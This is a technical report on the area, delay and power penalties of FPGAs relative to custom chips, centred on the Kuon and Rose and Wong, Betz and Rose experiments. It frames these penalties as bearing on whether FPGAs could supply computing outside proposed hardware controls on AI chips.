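# How much less efficient FPGAs are than custom chips, and how much general-purpose computing they could supply

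## What an FPGA is and what it is compared with

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the user sets after manufacture, whereas the wiring of an ordinary chip never changes. It contains a large grid of small logic elements with no preset function, with wires and switches between them. Loading a file of settings turns the grid into a particular circuit, and loading another file replaces that circuit. The American company Xilinx, now part of AMD, made the first commercially successful FPGA in 1985. Engineers use FPGAs in mobile-phone base stations, network switches and data centres, and to try out chip designs before paying to fabricate them.

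Because an FPGA is flexible, it needs more silicon area and power than a custom chip doing the same job, and it runs more slowly. The size of this gap used to interest mainly engineers choosing between the two. It now also matters for proposals to build controls into AI processors, because anyone with an FPGA can configure it as a processor that lacks them.

### A one-bit adder in an FPGA

The basic logic element of an FPGA is the lookup table (LUT), a small memory that stores the output of a logic function for every possible input. A one-bit adder shows how it works. The adder takes two bits, A and B, plus a carry from the column to the right, and produces a sum bit and a carry for the column to the left. The sum is 1 when an odd number of the inputs are 1, and the carry is 1 when at least two of them are, as in the truth table that Abraham (2020), in *Design of Adders*, gives:

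| A | B | Carry in | Sum | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

To put this adder in an FPGA, the design software copies the sum column into one lookup table and the carry column into another. The inputs then serve as an address, so the chip looks up the result instead of adding with gates. With A = 1, B = 0 and a carry of 1, both tables output their sixth entry, giving a sum of 0 and a carry of 1, which together are binary 10, or two. A table with K inputs needs 2^K memory cells (Boutros and Betz, 2023, *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture*), so each extra input doubles the storage. Most commercial designs use tables of four to six inputs.

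The carry must reach the tables for the next column. The chip already has wires for this, in channels between blocks of logic. The software picks a chain of wire segments and sets the switches along it. One switch puts the signal onto a wire, another may turn it around a corner, and one more delivers it to the right input. In most recent FPGAs each switch is a multiplexer, a circuit that passes on one of several incoming signals, and more memory cells hold its setting. Designers limit the number of possible connections, so that a given pin typically connects to 10% or fewer of the wires that pass it. Even so, programmable routing commonly accounts for at least half of the fabric's area and at least half of the delay along a circuit's slowest path.

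Each of these table entries and switch positions is a bit in configuration memory. An FPGA has millions of these bits, which a controller on the chip loads at power-up from a file called the bitstream. The designer describes the circuit in a hardware description language, and software generates the bitstream by working out the tables, where to put them and how to connect them. Overwriting the adder's bits makes the same cells compute something else.

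FPGA manufacturers now put fixed carry circuits and dedicated carry wires into the logic blocks, which makes a 32-bit adder 3.4 times faster. Without them, the carry would have to ripple through one table after another, with a stretch of routing between each. Boutros and Betz cite a finding that addition and subtraction occupy 22% of the logic elements in one large set of test circuits. Manufacturers also adopted tables that can be split. The six-input table in Altera's basic unit, the adaptive logic module (ALM), can serve as two smaller ones, so small functions waste less of it.

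### The same adder in fixed silicon

On a fixed chip, the adder needs no memory. A designer can build it from two exclusive-or gates in series, which compute the sum, and a majority gate, which computes the carry. The gates come from a library of ready-made parts called standard cells and are connected by permanent metal wiring. Many libraries also offer the whole adder as a single cell with three inputs and two outputs. One example is *sky130_fd_sc_hd__fah*, from SkyWater PDK's open library for 130-nanometre chips. Lecture slides by Tu (2019) show the adder built with 28 transistors, or 24 in another design.

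The FPGA version of the adder takes about 250 transistors, nine times the 28 in the custom version, before counting any routing. It uses two four-input tables, which hold 32 memory cells in total. Half of these cells are redundant because the adder has only three inputs. At the usual six transistors per cell, the memory takes 192 transistors, and the switching tree that reads out each table adds another 30. If routing takes half the area, the factor doubles to eighteen.

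This estimate is crude. Transistor counts only approximate area, the built-in carry circuits would lower the figure, and buffers and idle flip-flops (one-bit stores that hold a value between clock ticks) would raise it. It is still within a factor of two of the average of 35 that Kuon and Rose measured in *Measuring the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (2007) for whole circuits made only of lookup tables and flip-flops.

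### Hard blocks and processors

Engineers call the tables, flip-flops and programmable wiring soft logic. Modern FPGAs also contain hard blocks, which are circuits with a fixed function, because soft logic is too wasteful for some jobs. It is most wasteful for memory. Boutros and Betz implemented a memory of 2,048 72-bit words on Altera's 40-nanometre Stratix IV. It took up 0.22 square millimetres in a single dedicated memory block and 68.8 square millimetres, or 313 times as much, in soft logic.

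The gain for arithmetic is smaller. A DSP (digital signal processing) block multiplies numbers and adds up the results. A signal filter that computes a weighted sum of 51 successive samples took up 0.63 square millimetres and ran at 510 MHz when built from DSP blocks. When built from soft logic, with weights that could change during use, it took up 5.35 square millimetres and ran at 217 MHz.

An FPGA's efficiency penalty relative to a custom chip depends on how much of the design fits the hard blocks. Hard blocks that a design cannot use waste chip area, so a study's area figure can change a good deal depending on whether the study counts the whole chip or only the blocks in use.

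Processors can be soft or hard. A soft processor is a CPU built from an FPGA's configurable resources. Altera's Nios II on a Stratix IV uses 1,130 lookup tables, 4 DSP blocks and 11 memory blocks, and runs at 250 MHz. Designers mostly use soft processors for control and housekeeping. A hard processor is a CPU fixed in silicon, either as its own chip or as a block inside an FPGA. AMD's Zynq UltraScale+ devices have four ARM cores next to the soft logic. Some of AMD's Versal devices also include a grid of AI engines, which are small hardened vector processors.

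### Standard cells, full custom and GPUs

An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip made for one fixed function. For most ASICs, software chooses standard cells, places them and routes the wires. In a full-custom chip, engineers design the critical circuits by hand at transistor level, as the makers of fast commercial CPUs long did. A GPU is also a fixed processor, with many arithmetic units that apply the same instruction to different data. Researchers can rarely build a GPU's circuits in an FPGA, so they compare the two on a task. The result also depends on memory speed, number format and how well each device is programmed.

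Standard-cell chips are themselves much less efficient than full-custom ones, or at least they used to be. In *Overview of the Factors Affecting the Power Consumption*, Chinnery and Keutzer reported in 2007 that custom designs reached 3 to 8 times the clock frequency of ASICs made in the same manufacturing technology, and that ASICs used 3 to 7 times the power for similar performance. Some of their best evidence comes from ARM processors. At 180 nanometres, Intel's full-custom XScale executed 510 million instructions a second (MIPS) on 150 milliwatts, while ARM's own pre-laid-out core needed 400 milliwatts for 500 MIPS. Cores that software laid out from scratch were another 1.3 to 1.4 times worse. Kuon and Rose cite a figure of 14.5 times for the density advantage of full-custom chips.

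These factors should not be applied to every FPGA result, because part of the speed gap comes from how designers divide a processor into pipeline stages, and that part disappears when a study builds the same pipeline both ways. The gap has also shrunk. In *High Performance and Low Power Design Techniques for ASIC and Custom* (2013), Chinnery put the speed difference below a factor of 2, with long design times holding back custom work. In his most striking example, Toshiba's synthesised version of a Cell chip processor unit, laid out by software, ran 12.5% faster than a custom version at the same 65 nanometres and took 30% less area.

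Even so, the result can change severalfold depending on which kind of chip the FPGA is compared with. Suppose a circuit runs 3 times slower in an FPGA than in standard cells. If a custom chip is twice as fast as the standard-cell one, the FPGA is 6 times slower than the custom chip. At the older gap of 3 to 8 times, it is 9 to 24 times slower. Manufacturers also lay out an FPGA's own logic blocks and routing as full-custom circuits, by hand, while software lays out a standard-cell ASIC. Comparing the two therefore understates how much efficiency is lost to programmability alone.

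Differences in process node can distort a comparison just as badly. A node is a generation of manufacturing technology, which the industry labels with a length in nanometres; a smaller length means a newer technology that fits more circuitry into the same area. One pre-laid-out ARM7 core in Chinnery and Keutzer went from 1.17 MIPS per milliwatt at 250 nanometres to 11.06 at 130, a ninefold gain over two node steps. An FPGA built one or two nodes behind the chip it is compared with can therefore look much worse for reasons unrelated to lookup tables.

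### What the ratios measure

The area ratio is the FPGA's silicon area divided by the custom chip's for the same function. The delay and power ratios are defined the same way. Delay is usually measured along the slowest path, which limits the clock speed. For all three, a higher ratio is worse for the FPGA.

The amount of silicon an FPGA needs to match a custom circuit's throughput depends on both area and delay. If a hypothetical custom circuit occupies 1 square millimetre and finishes 300 million tasks a second, an FPGA version that is 10 times larger and 3 times slower occupies 10 square millimetres and finishes 100 million. Matching the custom circuit therefore takes three copies, which occupy 30 square millimetres. The area-delay product, which is area multiplied by time taken, is also 30 times larger for the FPGA, because it measures the silicon needed for a given throughput. This assumes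 that the work can be split across copies. In one long calculation where each step depends on the one before, extra silicon doesn't help, and the FPGA remains 3 times slower.

Power needs more care, because a chip that draws more of it may also finish more work. Energy per operation is power divided by operations per second. If both versions run at the same clock, the power ratio and the energy ratio are equal; if each runs as fast as it can, the energy ratio is the power ratio times the delay ratio. Boutros and Betz compare an FPGA with a Texas Instruments signal processor on the 51-sample filter, after scaling the processor's figures to the FPGA's node. The FPGA drew 1,046 milliwatts against 28, which is 37 times the power. It also produced 288 times as many samples a second, and so used 7.7 times less energy for each. (The rival there was a processor working through instructions. A fixed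 filter circuit would be a much harder opponent.)

About 80% of the FPGA's power in that test was static, meaning the chip draws it regardless of how much of its logic is busy. Filling the device with 49 copies of the filter raised the power only ninefold, so a test on a nearly empty FPGA overstates the power each filter needs on a full one. Energy use also depends on supply voltage. The XScale used 4.4 times less energy per instruction at 1.0 volt than at 1.8, but ran at about two-fifths of the speed.

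Peak performance is the number of arithmetic units times the clock rate times the operations each unit completes per cycle. Manufacturers quote it in TOPS, trillions of operations per second, for a stated number format such as 8-bit integers. An FPGA with 1,000 multiply-and-add units at 500 MHz has a peak of 1 TOPS, counting the multiplication and the addition separately. If slow routing limits the user's circuit to 250 MHz and the units wait for data 60% of the time, it delivers 0.2 TOPS. CPUs and GPUs also fall short of their peaks, but their clock rates do not depend on a circuit designed by the user.

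### Controls built into processors

Several groups have proposed governing AI through the chips that run it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe AI chips that could report how much computing a training run used, show where they are, and operate only with a cryptographic licence. They stress that the target is narrow, since high-end data-centre AI chips were under 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that found no functional prototypes of on-chip mechanisms. Location tracking is the closest to becoming law. In November 2026 the US Senate was considering whether to include the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for advanced AI chips, in the annual defence bill, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told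 Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

Regulating only some chips works only if the others make poor substitutes. An FPGA's soft logic has no fixed processor design when it leaves the factory, so there is nowhere in it to put a meter or licence check, and its owner can load a processor that has neither. Regulators could instead require controls in the fixed parts, such as the hard ARM cores, the AI engines, or the controller that loads the bitstream, which on many devices can already decrypt it with a private key. A location check there looks no harder than in a GPU, but counting operations would be awkward because the user's circuit determines what an operation is. Without such measures, FPGAs would offer ungoverned computing, meaning computing on chips without the controls that a scheme requires of processors. How much they could supply depends on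 how many exist and how much less efficient they are than custom chips. At a penalty of 10, a warehouse of FPGAs might replace a useful number of processors, but at 1,000 it would hardly be worth running.

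## The same circuits built both ways: the Kuon and Rose experiment

Before 2006, published estimates of how much area FPGAs need ranged from 7 to 88 times that of custom chips. Kuon and Rose, both at the University of Toronto, then measured the ratio directly by building a set of circuits in an FPGA and again in standard cells at the same 90-nanometre node. They published their results in 2006 and revised them in 2007. In the revised results, circuits built from soft logic took up 35 times as much area on average in the FPGA, were 3.4 to 4.6 times slower, and used 14 times as much dynamic power, the power a chip draws when its signals switch.

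### Estimates before 2006

The oldest of these estimates comes from a 1992 textbook that Rose wrote with Brown, Francis and Vranesic. It reported that FPGAs were 8 to 12 times less dense than mask-programmable gate arrays and about 3 times slower. A gate array is a chip on which the factory lays down the transistors in advance and customises only the wiring. Kuon and Rose explain that the evidence was thin. The density figure came from the largest gate counts on offer in each technology, which may have overstated the capacity of FPGAs, and the speed figure came from anecdotes about clock rates. In an older study of five circuits, standard cells were 33% to 62% smaller than gate arrays and 9% to 13% faster. Kuon and Rose combined the two sources to estimate that FPGAs take up 12 to 38 times as much area as standard cells (simple division gives 12 to 32) and have 3.3 to 3.5 times the delay.

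A second estimate came from engineers at IBM and Xilinx who were planning an ASIC with blocks of FPGA logic inside it. In *A Hybrid ASIC and FPGA Architecture*, Zuchowski, Reynolds and colleagues compared the delay, power and density of ASIC gates with those of FPGA lookup tables at four nodes, from 250 to 90 nanometres. A lookup table was 12 to 14 times slower than a gate and used over 500 times the dynamic power, while the ASIC fitted about 45 times as many gates into the same area. But a lookup table does the work of several gates. If one table replaces a chain of four gates, a table that is 14 times slower than a gate makes the circuit only 3.5 times slower. The density figure has a similar weakness, because it depends on an estimate of how many gates a block of tables can replace.

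Wilton and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing a complete function, but only one. They moved the next-state logic of a chip-testing interface, which determines the controller's next step, into programmable logic. It was 88 times larger than in standard cells but only 2 times slower. One small piece of control logic is weak evidence of how filters, encryption or processors would compare.

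Compton and Hauck produced the lowest figure, 7.2 times the area, from eight applications that included radar and image processing. The hard memories and multipliers in their Xilinx Virtex-II helped keep the ratio down, as did their method of counting area. Each application contained at least two circuits, and because an FPGA can hold them one after another, they counted only the largest on the FPGA side. On the standard-cell side, they counted every circuit for five of the applications, whose ratios average about 4, and only the largest for the other three, whose ratios average about 12. The 7.2 figure therefore partly reflects reuse of the FPGA, which helps only users who run one circuit at a time.

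### How the experiment worked

The FPGA was Altera's Stratix II, which TSMC manufactured at 90 nanometres. The standard cells came from STMicroelectronics, also at 90 nanometres, and both versions ran at 1.2 volts. The two manufacturers' processes are not identical, but Kuon and Rose judged them close enough to compare. They picked the Stratix II because Altera gave them the silicon area of its individual blocks. Those areas were confidential, so Kuon and Rose published only ratios.

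The circuits came from OpenCores, a public library of hardware designs, and from projects at the University of Toronto. All were written in Verilog or VHDL, the two main hardware description languages, so the same source could be used for both the FPGA and the custom chip. No single synthesis program, which turns the source into logic, handled both targets well, so Kuon and Rose used two. Because the two programs might have built rather different circuits, they counted the flip-flops each produced and rejected any design where the counts differed by more than 5%. They also made sure that some circuits needed multipliers or memory and others did not. In the 2006 version, they listed 23 circuits, including encryption engines, error-correction coders, filters, an Ethernet circuit, two small processors and a ray tracer. The smallest used 68 of the half-ALM tables in a Stratix II, and the largest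 used 16,544.

For the FPGA versions, Kuon and Rose used Altera's own software for synthesis, placement and routing. The circuits filled only part of a chip, and the software tends not to pack a design tightly when there is room to spare. Kuon and Rose changed its settings to make it fit the logic into a compact rectangle, as it would have to on a nearly full device. Placement starts from a random seed that affects the final clock speed, so they ran every design with five seeds and kept the fastest result.

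The standard-cell version took more steps. Kuon and Rose first gave the synthesis software an impossible target, a 2 GHz clock and zero area, to push it towards the fastest circuit it could find. They then reset the target to the speed it had reached and ran it again to shrink the parts of the circuit that were not on the slowest path. They also added scan chains, which link the flip-flops together so that the factory can test each chip. The FPGA version didn't need them, because an FPGA's manufacturer tests the chip before selling it. Kuon and Rose filled 85% of the placement rows with cells, or 75% in designs with large memories, and left the rest empty to make routing easier. After routing the wires over seven layers of metal, they extracted the wires' electrical properties and used them to calculate delay and power.

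The ASIC's area was that of the finished core, including memories. The FPGA's area included only the blocks that the design used and the routing around them. A block counted in full even if the design used a single bit of it. Delay was that of the slowest path under worst-case conditions.

To compare power, Kuon and Rose ran both versions of each circuit at 33 MHz, a speed every circuit could reach on both chips, so that both versions did the same work in the same time. They used realistic test inputs for the circuits that came with them, only 5 of the 23 in 2006. For the rest, they assumed that all wires switched equally often. No real circuit behaves like that, but they made the same assumption for both chips, and the circuits with realistic inputs showed no consistent bias. All three measures left out the input and output circuits that connect a chip to the outside world.

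### Results by type of circuit

The averages in the table are from the 2007 version of Kuon and Rose. The last column is the product of the area ratio and the delay ratio for the fastest parts.

| Parts of the FPGA used | Area ratio | Delay ratio, fastest parts | Delay ratio, slowest parts | Dynamic power ratio | Area × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft logic only | 35 | 3.4 | 4.6 | 14 | 119 |
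| Soft logic and DSP blocks | 25 | 3.5 | 4.6 | 12 | 88 |
| Soft logic and memory blocks | 33 | 3.5 | 4.8 | 14 | 116 |
| Soft logic, DSP and memory blocks | 18 | 3.0 | 4.1 | 7.1 | 54 |

Individual circuits vary a good deal around these averages, with area ratios from 17 to 54 for soft logic alone. The figure of 18 for circuits with both kinds of hard block is especially uncertain, because the 2006 list had only three such circuits, with area ratios of 9.8, 25 and 36.

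Delay has two columns because manufacturers test finished FPGAs and sell them in speed grades. The fastest grade shows the best speed an FPGA buyer can get. ASIC makers generally do not sort their chips by speed, so a designer has to assume the slowest one the factory might produce. The fairer comparison is therefore with the slowest FPGA grade, which raises the delay ratio by about a third.

Some of these numbers are sensitive to how the experiment was set up, as the revision between 2006 and 2007 shows. Kuon and Rose first reported an area ratio of 40 for soft logic, before they changed the software settings to pack the logic tightly. The delay ratio for circuits with memory blocks changed more, from 2.3 in 2006, when they could obtain only slow, low-power memories for the ASIC version, to 3.5 in 2007, when they used faster ones. Memory blocks had seemed to narrow the FPGA's speed disadvantage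 only because the ASIC's memories were slow.

Both versions ran at the same clock speed, so the power ratio also applies to energy. An FPGA doing a fixed amount of work in soft logic uses about 14 times the switching energy of an ASIC at the same node. In 2006 this ratio also varied between circuits, from about 4 for two encryption circuits with memory blocks to 26 for another encryption circuit built only in soft logic.

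Kuon and Rose also measured static power, which comes from leakage through the transistors, but decided they could not use the results. For soft logic, the FPGA leaked 87 times as much as the ASIC with typical chips at 25 °C, but only 5.4 times as much with worst-case chips at 85 °C. They distrusted both numbers for several reasons. Designers care mostly about the worst case, so chipmakers put less effort into modeling typical chips accurately. The worst-case models for the standard cells assumed a different temperature, which Kuon and Rose had to correct for using simulations of a few cells. Leakage also depends heavily on the manufacturing process, and they did not know how cautious the estimates from their two manufacturers were. In addition, a manufacturer can discard chips that leak too much, so the figure depends partly on commercial decisions. The experiment therefore gives no reliable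 ratio for total power, although circuits with a higher area ratio also tended to have a higher static power ratio, with a correlation of about 0.8.

### Where the area goes

An FPGA's extra area is mostly programmable wiring. Kuon and Rose checked their result against a model, from their earlier work on automatic FPGA design, of a chip like Xilinx's Virtex-E. Each tile of that chip contains one cluster of logic and the routing next to it. The lookup tables and flip-flops, which do the logic a standard-cell chip would also have to do, filled only 3.4% of the tile. The rest was circuitry for making connections programmable. If the standard-cell version needs about the same area for its own gates and flip-flops, the FPGA must be at least 100 / 3.4 = 29 times larger.

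This calculation doesn't depend on the benchmarks, so its closeness to 35 is reassuring. It assumes that a table is about the same size as the gates it replaces. But for a function as simple as a one-bit adder, the table is far bigger than the gates, which is one reason to treat 29 as a minimum.

The main experiment ignored the advantage that FPGAs get from manual layout, but the earlier work gives a rough value for it. In *Automated FPGA Design, Verification and Layout*, Kuon (2004) found that an automatic layout of one commercial FPGA architecture took 36% more area than the manual one. If the same held for the Stratix II, a version laid out by software would be about 48 times as large as the ASIC, instead of 35 times. The figure of 35 is still the better one for FPGAs that people can buy.

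### Why hard blocks save area but not time

A hard multiplier is essentially an ASIC multiplier with a programmable connection to the rest of the chip, so it avoids most of the area penalty. Its effect is clearest in the circuits that Kuon and Rose built twice in the FPGA, once without DSP blocks and once with them. The table gives the 2006 FPGA-to-ASIC ratios, with delays for the fastest parts.

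| Circuit | Area, without → with DSP blocks | Delay, without → with | Dynamic power, without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| fir3 | 45 → 20 | 3.9 → 3.4 | 12 → 7.4 |
| diffeq | 44 → 13 | 4.0 → 4.1 | 15 → 12 |
| diffeq2 | 43 → 15 | 3.9 → 4.0 | 16 → 12 |
| molecular | 55 → 45 | 4.4 → 4.5 | 15 → 15 |
| rs_decoder1 | 55 → 61 | 2.2 → 2.7 | 13 → 16 |
| rs_decoder2 | 48 → 43 | 2.0 → 2.2 | 11 → 11 |

Area fell by more than half in three of the six circuits, but five of the six became slightly slower. This surprised Kuon and Rose, who looked into each case. The molecular circuit needed more multipliers than the chip had, so its slowest path still ran through one made of soft logic. The two decoders multiplied 5-bit and 8-bit numbers, too small to gain much from 9-bit hard multipliers. In rs_decoder1, the hard multipliers took more area than the soft logic they replaced. The two diffeq circuits multiplied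 32-bit numbers in hardware designed for 36-bit ones, and did two multiplications in a row without storing the result in between. DSP blocks also sit at fixed positions on the chip, so signals may have to travel further to reach them, which can cancel the time saved inside the multiplier.

Moving any function into a hard block saves area, but it speeds up the clock only if it shortens the circuit's slowest path. The DSP blocks would presumably have helped more in designs whose slowest path went through a multiplication of the right size, and Kuon and Rose expected that a larger set of circuits would have included such designs. Designers who write for a particular FPGA can also arrange their arithmetic to suit its blocks, but the arithmetic in these general-purpose designs was not tailored in this way.

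### Silicon for equal throughput

For soft logic, Kuon and Rose multiplied the area and delay ratios and concluded that an FPGA needs at least 35 × 3.4 = 119 times the silicon area of an ASIC to do the same work per second. With the slowest speed grade, the figure is 161. Both figures are minimums because they assume the work divides perfectly among copies of the circuit.

Circuits also vary widely around this average. Multiplying area by delay for each soft-logic circuit in the 2006 tables gives products from 52, for a small trigonometry circuit, to 242, for the molecular circuit. Among the circuits with hard blocks, the lowest product is about 25, for a filter called fir24. An estimate that used 119 for a specific computation could therefore be wrong by a factor of two or more.

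Kuon and Rose also estimated the lowest area ratio that hard blocks could achieve. They imagined a design that used all the soft logic, memories and multipliers on a Stratix II. They assumed a ratio of 35 for the soft logic, 1 for the large memory blocks and 2 for the other hard blocks, and got 4.7 for the whole device. At a delay ratio of 3.0 to 3.5, such a design would need 14 to 16 times the ASIC's silicon for equal throughput.

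The 4.7 figure is hard to reach. For a circuit to achieve it, soft logic would have to fill 61% to 81% of the FPGA, depending on how the hard area is split between large memories and other blocks. Yet soft logic is so inefficient that it would replace only about a tenth of the ASIC's silicon. The other nine-tenths would have to be memories and arithmetic units that match the FPGA's blocks in number and size. A chip for multiplying large matrices might come close to this, but a circuit made mostly of control logic would leave many of the blocks idle.

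### Choices that raise or lower the ratios

Several of the study's choices make the FPGA look better than it would in practice. Most importantly, Kuon and Rose counted only the blocks that each design used, whereas someone who buys an FPGA pays for the whole chip, which comes in a few fixed sizes and with a fixed mix of logic, memory and multipliers. This hardly affects their measurement of the overhead of programmability itself, but it matters a lot for estimating what existing FPGAs could do, since nobody can turn an unused multiplier into more soft logic. Other choices put the ASIC at a disadvantage. Kuon and Rose lacked the fastest type of standard cell that the process allowed, and they designed every ASIC for top speed but measured its power at 33 MHz. A designer who needed only the FPGA's speed could have used power-saving techniques, so the power ratio of 14 is probably too low for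 that case.

Other choices in the experiment made the FPGA look worse. Counting the full area of every logic cluster a design used, including any unused ALMs, raised the area ratio for soft logic from 32 to 35. The lower figure assumes that software could always fill every cluster without slowing the circuit down, so the true value lies between the two. The small benchmarks also favored the ASIC. A larger ASIC needs bigger buffers and more empty space because its signals travel farther, whereas an FPGA's wiring is already built for designs that fill the chip. The Stratix II's clock network can also serve a much larger circuit than any of the benchmarks, so it probably used a disproportionate share of the power.

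Leaving out inputs and outputs also made the FPGA look worse. By past estimates, these use 7% to 14% of total dynamic power, and an FPGA's input and output circuits are hard blocks with limited programmability. If they take 10% of the FPGA's dynamic power and the ASIC's use just as many watts, the ratio for the whole chip falls from 14 to about 6. This assumption is extreme, but it shows that the core ratio does not translate directly into an electricity bill. Area can also matter less than the ratio suggests, because some chips have so many connections that the pads around the edge determine their size, and for small chips the package may cost more than the silicon.

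An area ratio of 35 is fair for soft logic, though it is more likely too low than too high for a real device that is partly empty. The delay ratio is the most dependable of the three, because it changed little from one class of circuits to another and agrees with the rough estimate from the 1992 textbook. The power ratio is the least certain, because most of it depends on an assumed switching rate and it excludes leakage.

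### Trading area for speed

A manufacturer could make FPGAs faster by making them larger, or smaller by making them slower, and Kuon later worked out how far this trade-off could go. Bigger transistors switch faster but take up more room. They also slow down the circuits that drive them. This is a particular problem in an FPGA because each wire feeds many switches, most of which a given design leaves unused, and enlarging one switch means enlarging all its copies.

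Kuon and Rose, in *Area and Delay Trade-offs in the Circuit and Architecture Design of FPGAs*, wrote software that chose the transistor sizes automatically. They gave it 58 architectures, which differed in the number of inputs to each lookup table, the number of tables in a cluster and the length of the wires. By asking for different balances between area and speed, they obtained 822 designs, and they tested each one on the same 20 benchmark circuits. They then discarded designs at the extremes, where a 1% gain in speed cost more than 3% in area or the reverse. These are the fastest, the most balanced and the smallest of the designs that remained:

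| Design | Inputs per lookup table | Tables per cluster | Area for all 20 circuits | Average delay | Area × delay, balanced design = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest | 7 | 8 | 131 mm² | 3.14 ns | 2.0 |
| Balanced | 4 | 8 | 45 mm² | 4.64 ns | 1.0 |
| Smallest | 3 | 6 | 37 mm² | 8.00 ns | 1.4 |

From the smallest to the largest of these, area changes by a factor of 3.6 and delay by a factor of 2.6. Kuon's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Navigating the Gap Between FPGAs and ASICs* (2007), gives a narrower useful range of 2.0 in area and 2.1 in delay. In both works, lookup table size was the most useful architectural feature to change. A larger table takes up more room but holds more logic, so a signal passes through fewer tables and less routing.

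Trading area against speed does not remove the penalty. If the balanced design had the average ratios of 35 in area and 3.4 in delay, the fastest design would be only 2.3 times slower than an ASIC but about 100 times larger. It would therefore need twice as much silicon as the balanced design for the same throughput. The smallest design would also do worse than the balanced one. Making an FPGA faster is worthwhile for a job that cannot run in parallel, but for large amounts of parallel work, a manufacturer gains nothing by moving away from the balanced design.

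### Newer nodes and later citations

The Stratix II is now two decades old, so its ratios may no longer apply. But FPGAs still have programmable wiring, the main cause of the gap, and both FPGAs and ASICs benefit from smaller transistors. Zuchowski and colleagues found that the delay of a lookup table relative to a gate changed little over four process nodes, which is some evidence that the speed gap is stable. Their density and power ratios varied more, for reasons that Kuon and Rose could not determine. On newer FPGAs with more hard blocks, designs that use those blocks should have lower area ratios, but there is less reason to expect a change for soft logic.

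No later study seems to have repeated the experiment on a full set of circuits at a recent node. Darvishi (2025), in *Practical Timing Closure in FPGA and ASIC Designs*, built one circuit both ways, with a 32-bit arithmetic unit, a register file and control logic. It ran at 425 MHz in a 20-nanometre Xilinx FPGA and at 1,250 MHz in a 7-nanometre ASIC, a ratio of 2.9. The slowest path went through four lookup tables in the FPGA and twelve gates in the ASIC. The ASIC's speed accounts for the time a flip-flop's input must be steady before the flip-flop stores it, but the FPGA's does not. Including that time for the FPGA raises the ratio to 3.2.

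The ASIC in this test used a much newer node, which should have widened the gap, but the result is slightly below the 3.4 that Kuon and Rose found. This suggests that the speed penalty has not grown since 2007 and may have shrunk, although a single circuit is weak evidence. Darvishi gives no silicon area for the FPGA version, so we cannot use his test to update the area ratio.

Darvishi also misquotes the original experiment, giving its area ratio as 5 to 15 and its power ratio as 5 to 14. The experiment's lowest average area ratio was 18, and a value near 5 appears only in the estimate for a device with every hard block in use. Applying Darvishi's lower area figure of 5 to soft logic would underestimate the silicon needed by a factor of seven.

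## The same processors built both ways

Kuon and Rose compared FPGAs with standard cells, mostly on small circuits. An FPGA configured as a processor competes with commercial CPUs, which are much larger and for a long time were full-custom designs. *Comparing FPGA vs. Custom CMOS and the Impact on Processor Microarchitecture* (Wong, Betz and Rose, 2011) compared four commercial CPUs with FPGA versions of the same designs. (CMOS is the standard transistor technology for digital chips, and custom CMOS here means a full-custom chip.) The FPGA versions took up 17 to 27 times as much area and had 18 to 26 times the delay. *Quantifying the Gap Between FPGA and Custom CMOS to Aid Microarchitectural Design* (Wong, Betz and Rose, 2014) extended the measurements of the parts inside a processor, which take up 2 to 210 times as much area on an FPGA as in custom CMOS.

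### How the comparison worked

Sun Microsystems published the source code of two of its server processors as OpenSPARC T1 and T2. Wong and colleagues compiled one core of each for the largest Stratix III, Altera's 65-nanometre FPGA. They left out debug features that only a custom chip needs, such as scan chains and spare memory cells. The published T2 design already lacked the original chip's encryption unit. Both cores execute instructions in program order and switch between threads, four on the T1 and eight on the T2.

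Because Intel's source code is not public, Wong and colleagues relied on existing FPGA versions of the low-power Atom, described by Wang and colleagues, and the much larger Nehalem, described by Schelle and colleagues. Neither version included the second-level cache. Wong and colleagues measured the area of the custom cores from photographs of the silicon, counting only the parts that the FPGA versions also contained. They compared speeds using the fastest model of each processor on sale and the fastest speed grade of the FPGA.

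The custom chips came from three process nodes, so Wong and colleagues scaled everything to 65 nanometres. They assumed that area halves with each new node. For delay, they used Intel's measurements of ring oscillators, which are loops of inverters used to measure how fast gates switch. These were 29% faster at 65 nanometres than at 90, and another 23% faster at 45. Ring oscillators capture little of the delay in wires, which improves less. The T2 comparison is the cleanest of the four because Sun's chip was already at 65 nanometres and needed no scaling. Wong and colleagues did not compare power, because published figures were scarce and came from different test conditions.

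### Results by processor

The clock speeds and areas below are the scaled values. The last column multiplies the two ratios.

| Processor | Custom chip's node | Clock, custom → FPGA | Core area, custom → FPGA | Delay ratio | Area ratio | Area × delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSPARC T1 | 90 nm | 1,800 → 79 MHz | 6.0 → 100 mm² | 23 | 17 | 390 |
| OpenSPARC T2 | 65 nm | 1,600 → 88 MHz | 11.7 → 294 mm² | 18 | 25 | 450 |
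| Intel Atom | 45 nm | over 1,300 → 50 MHz | 12.8 → 350 mm² | 26 | 27 | 700 |
| Intel Nehalem | 45 nm | 3,000 MHz → no usable figure | 51 → 1,240 mm² | – | 24 | – |

The Nehalem has no delay ratio because its core did not fit in one FPGA. It needed about three times the capacity of the largest Virtex-5, Xilinx's 65-nanometre device, and Schelle and colleagues spread it over five chips. Signals between the chips had to take turns on the same connections, so each processor cycle lasted until all of them had crossed. The whole thing ran at 520 kHz. Dividing 3,000 MHz by that gives a ratio of almost 5,800, but most of it reflects the links between the chips and not the speed of FPGA logic. (It is still a fair warning to anyone who wants to run a processor too large for a single FPGA.)

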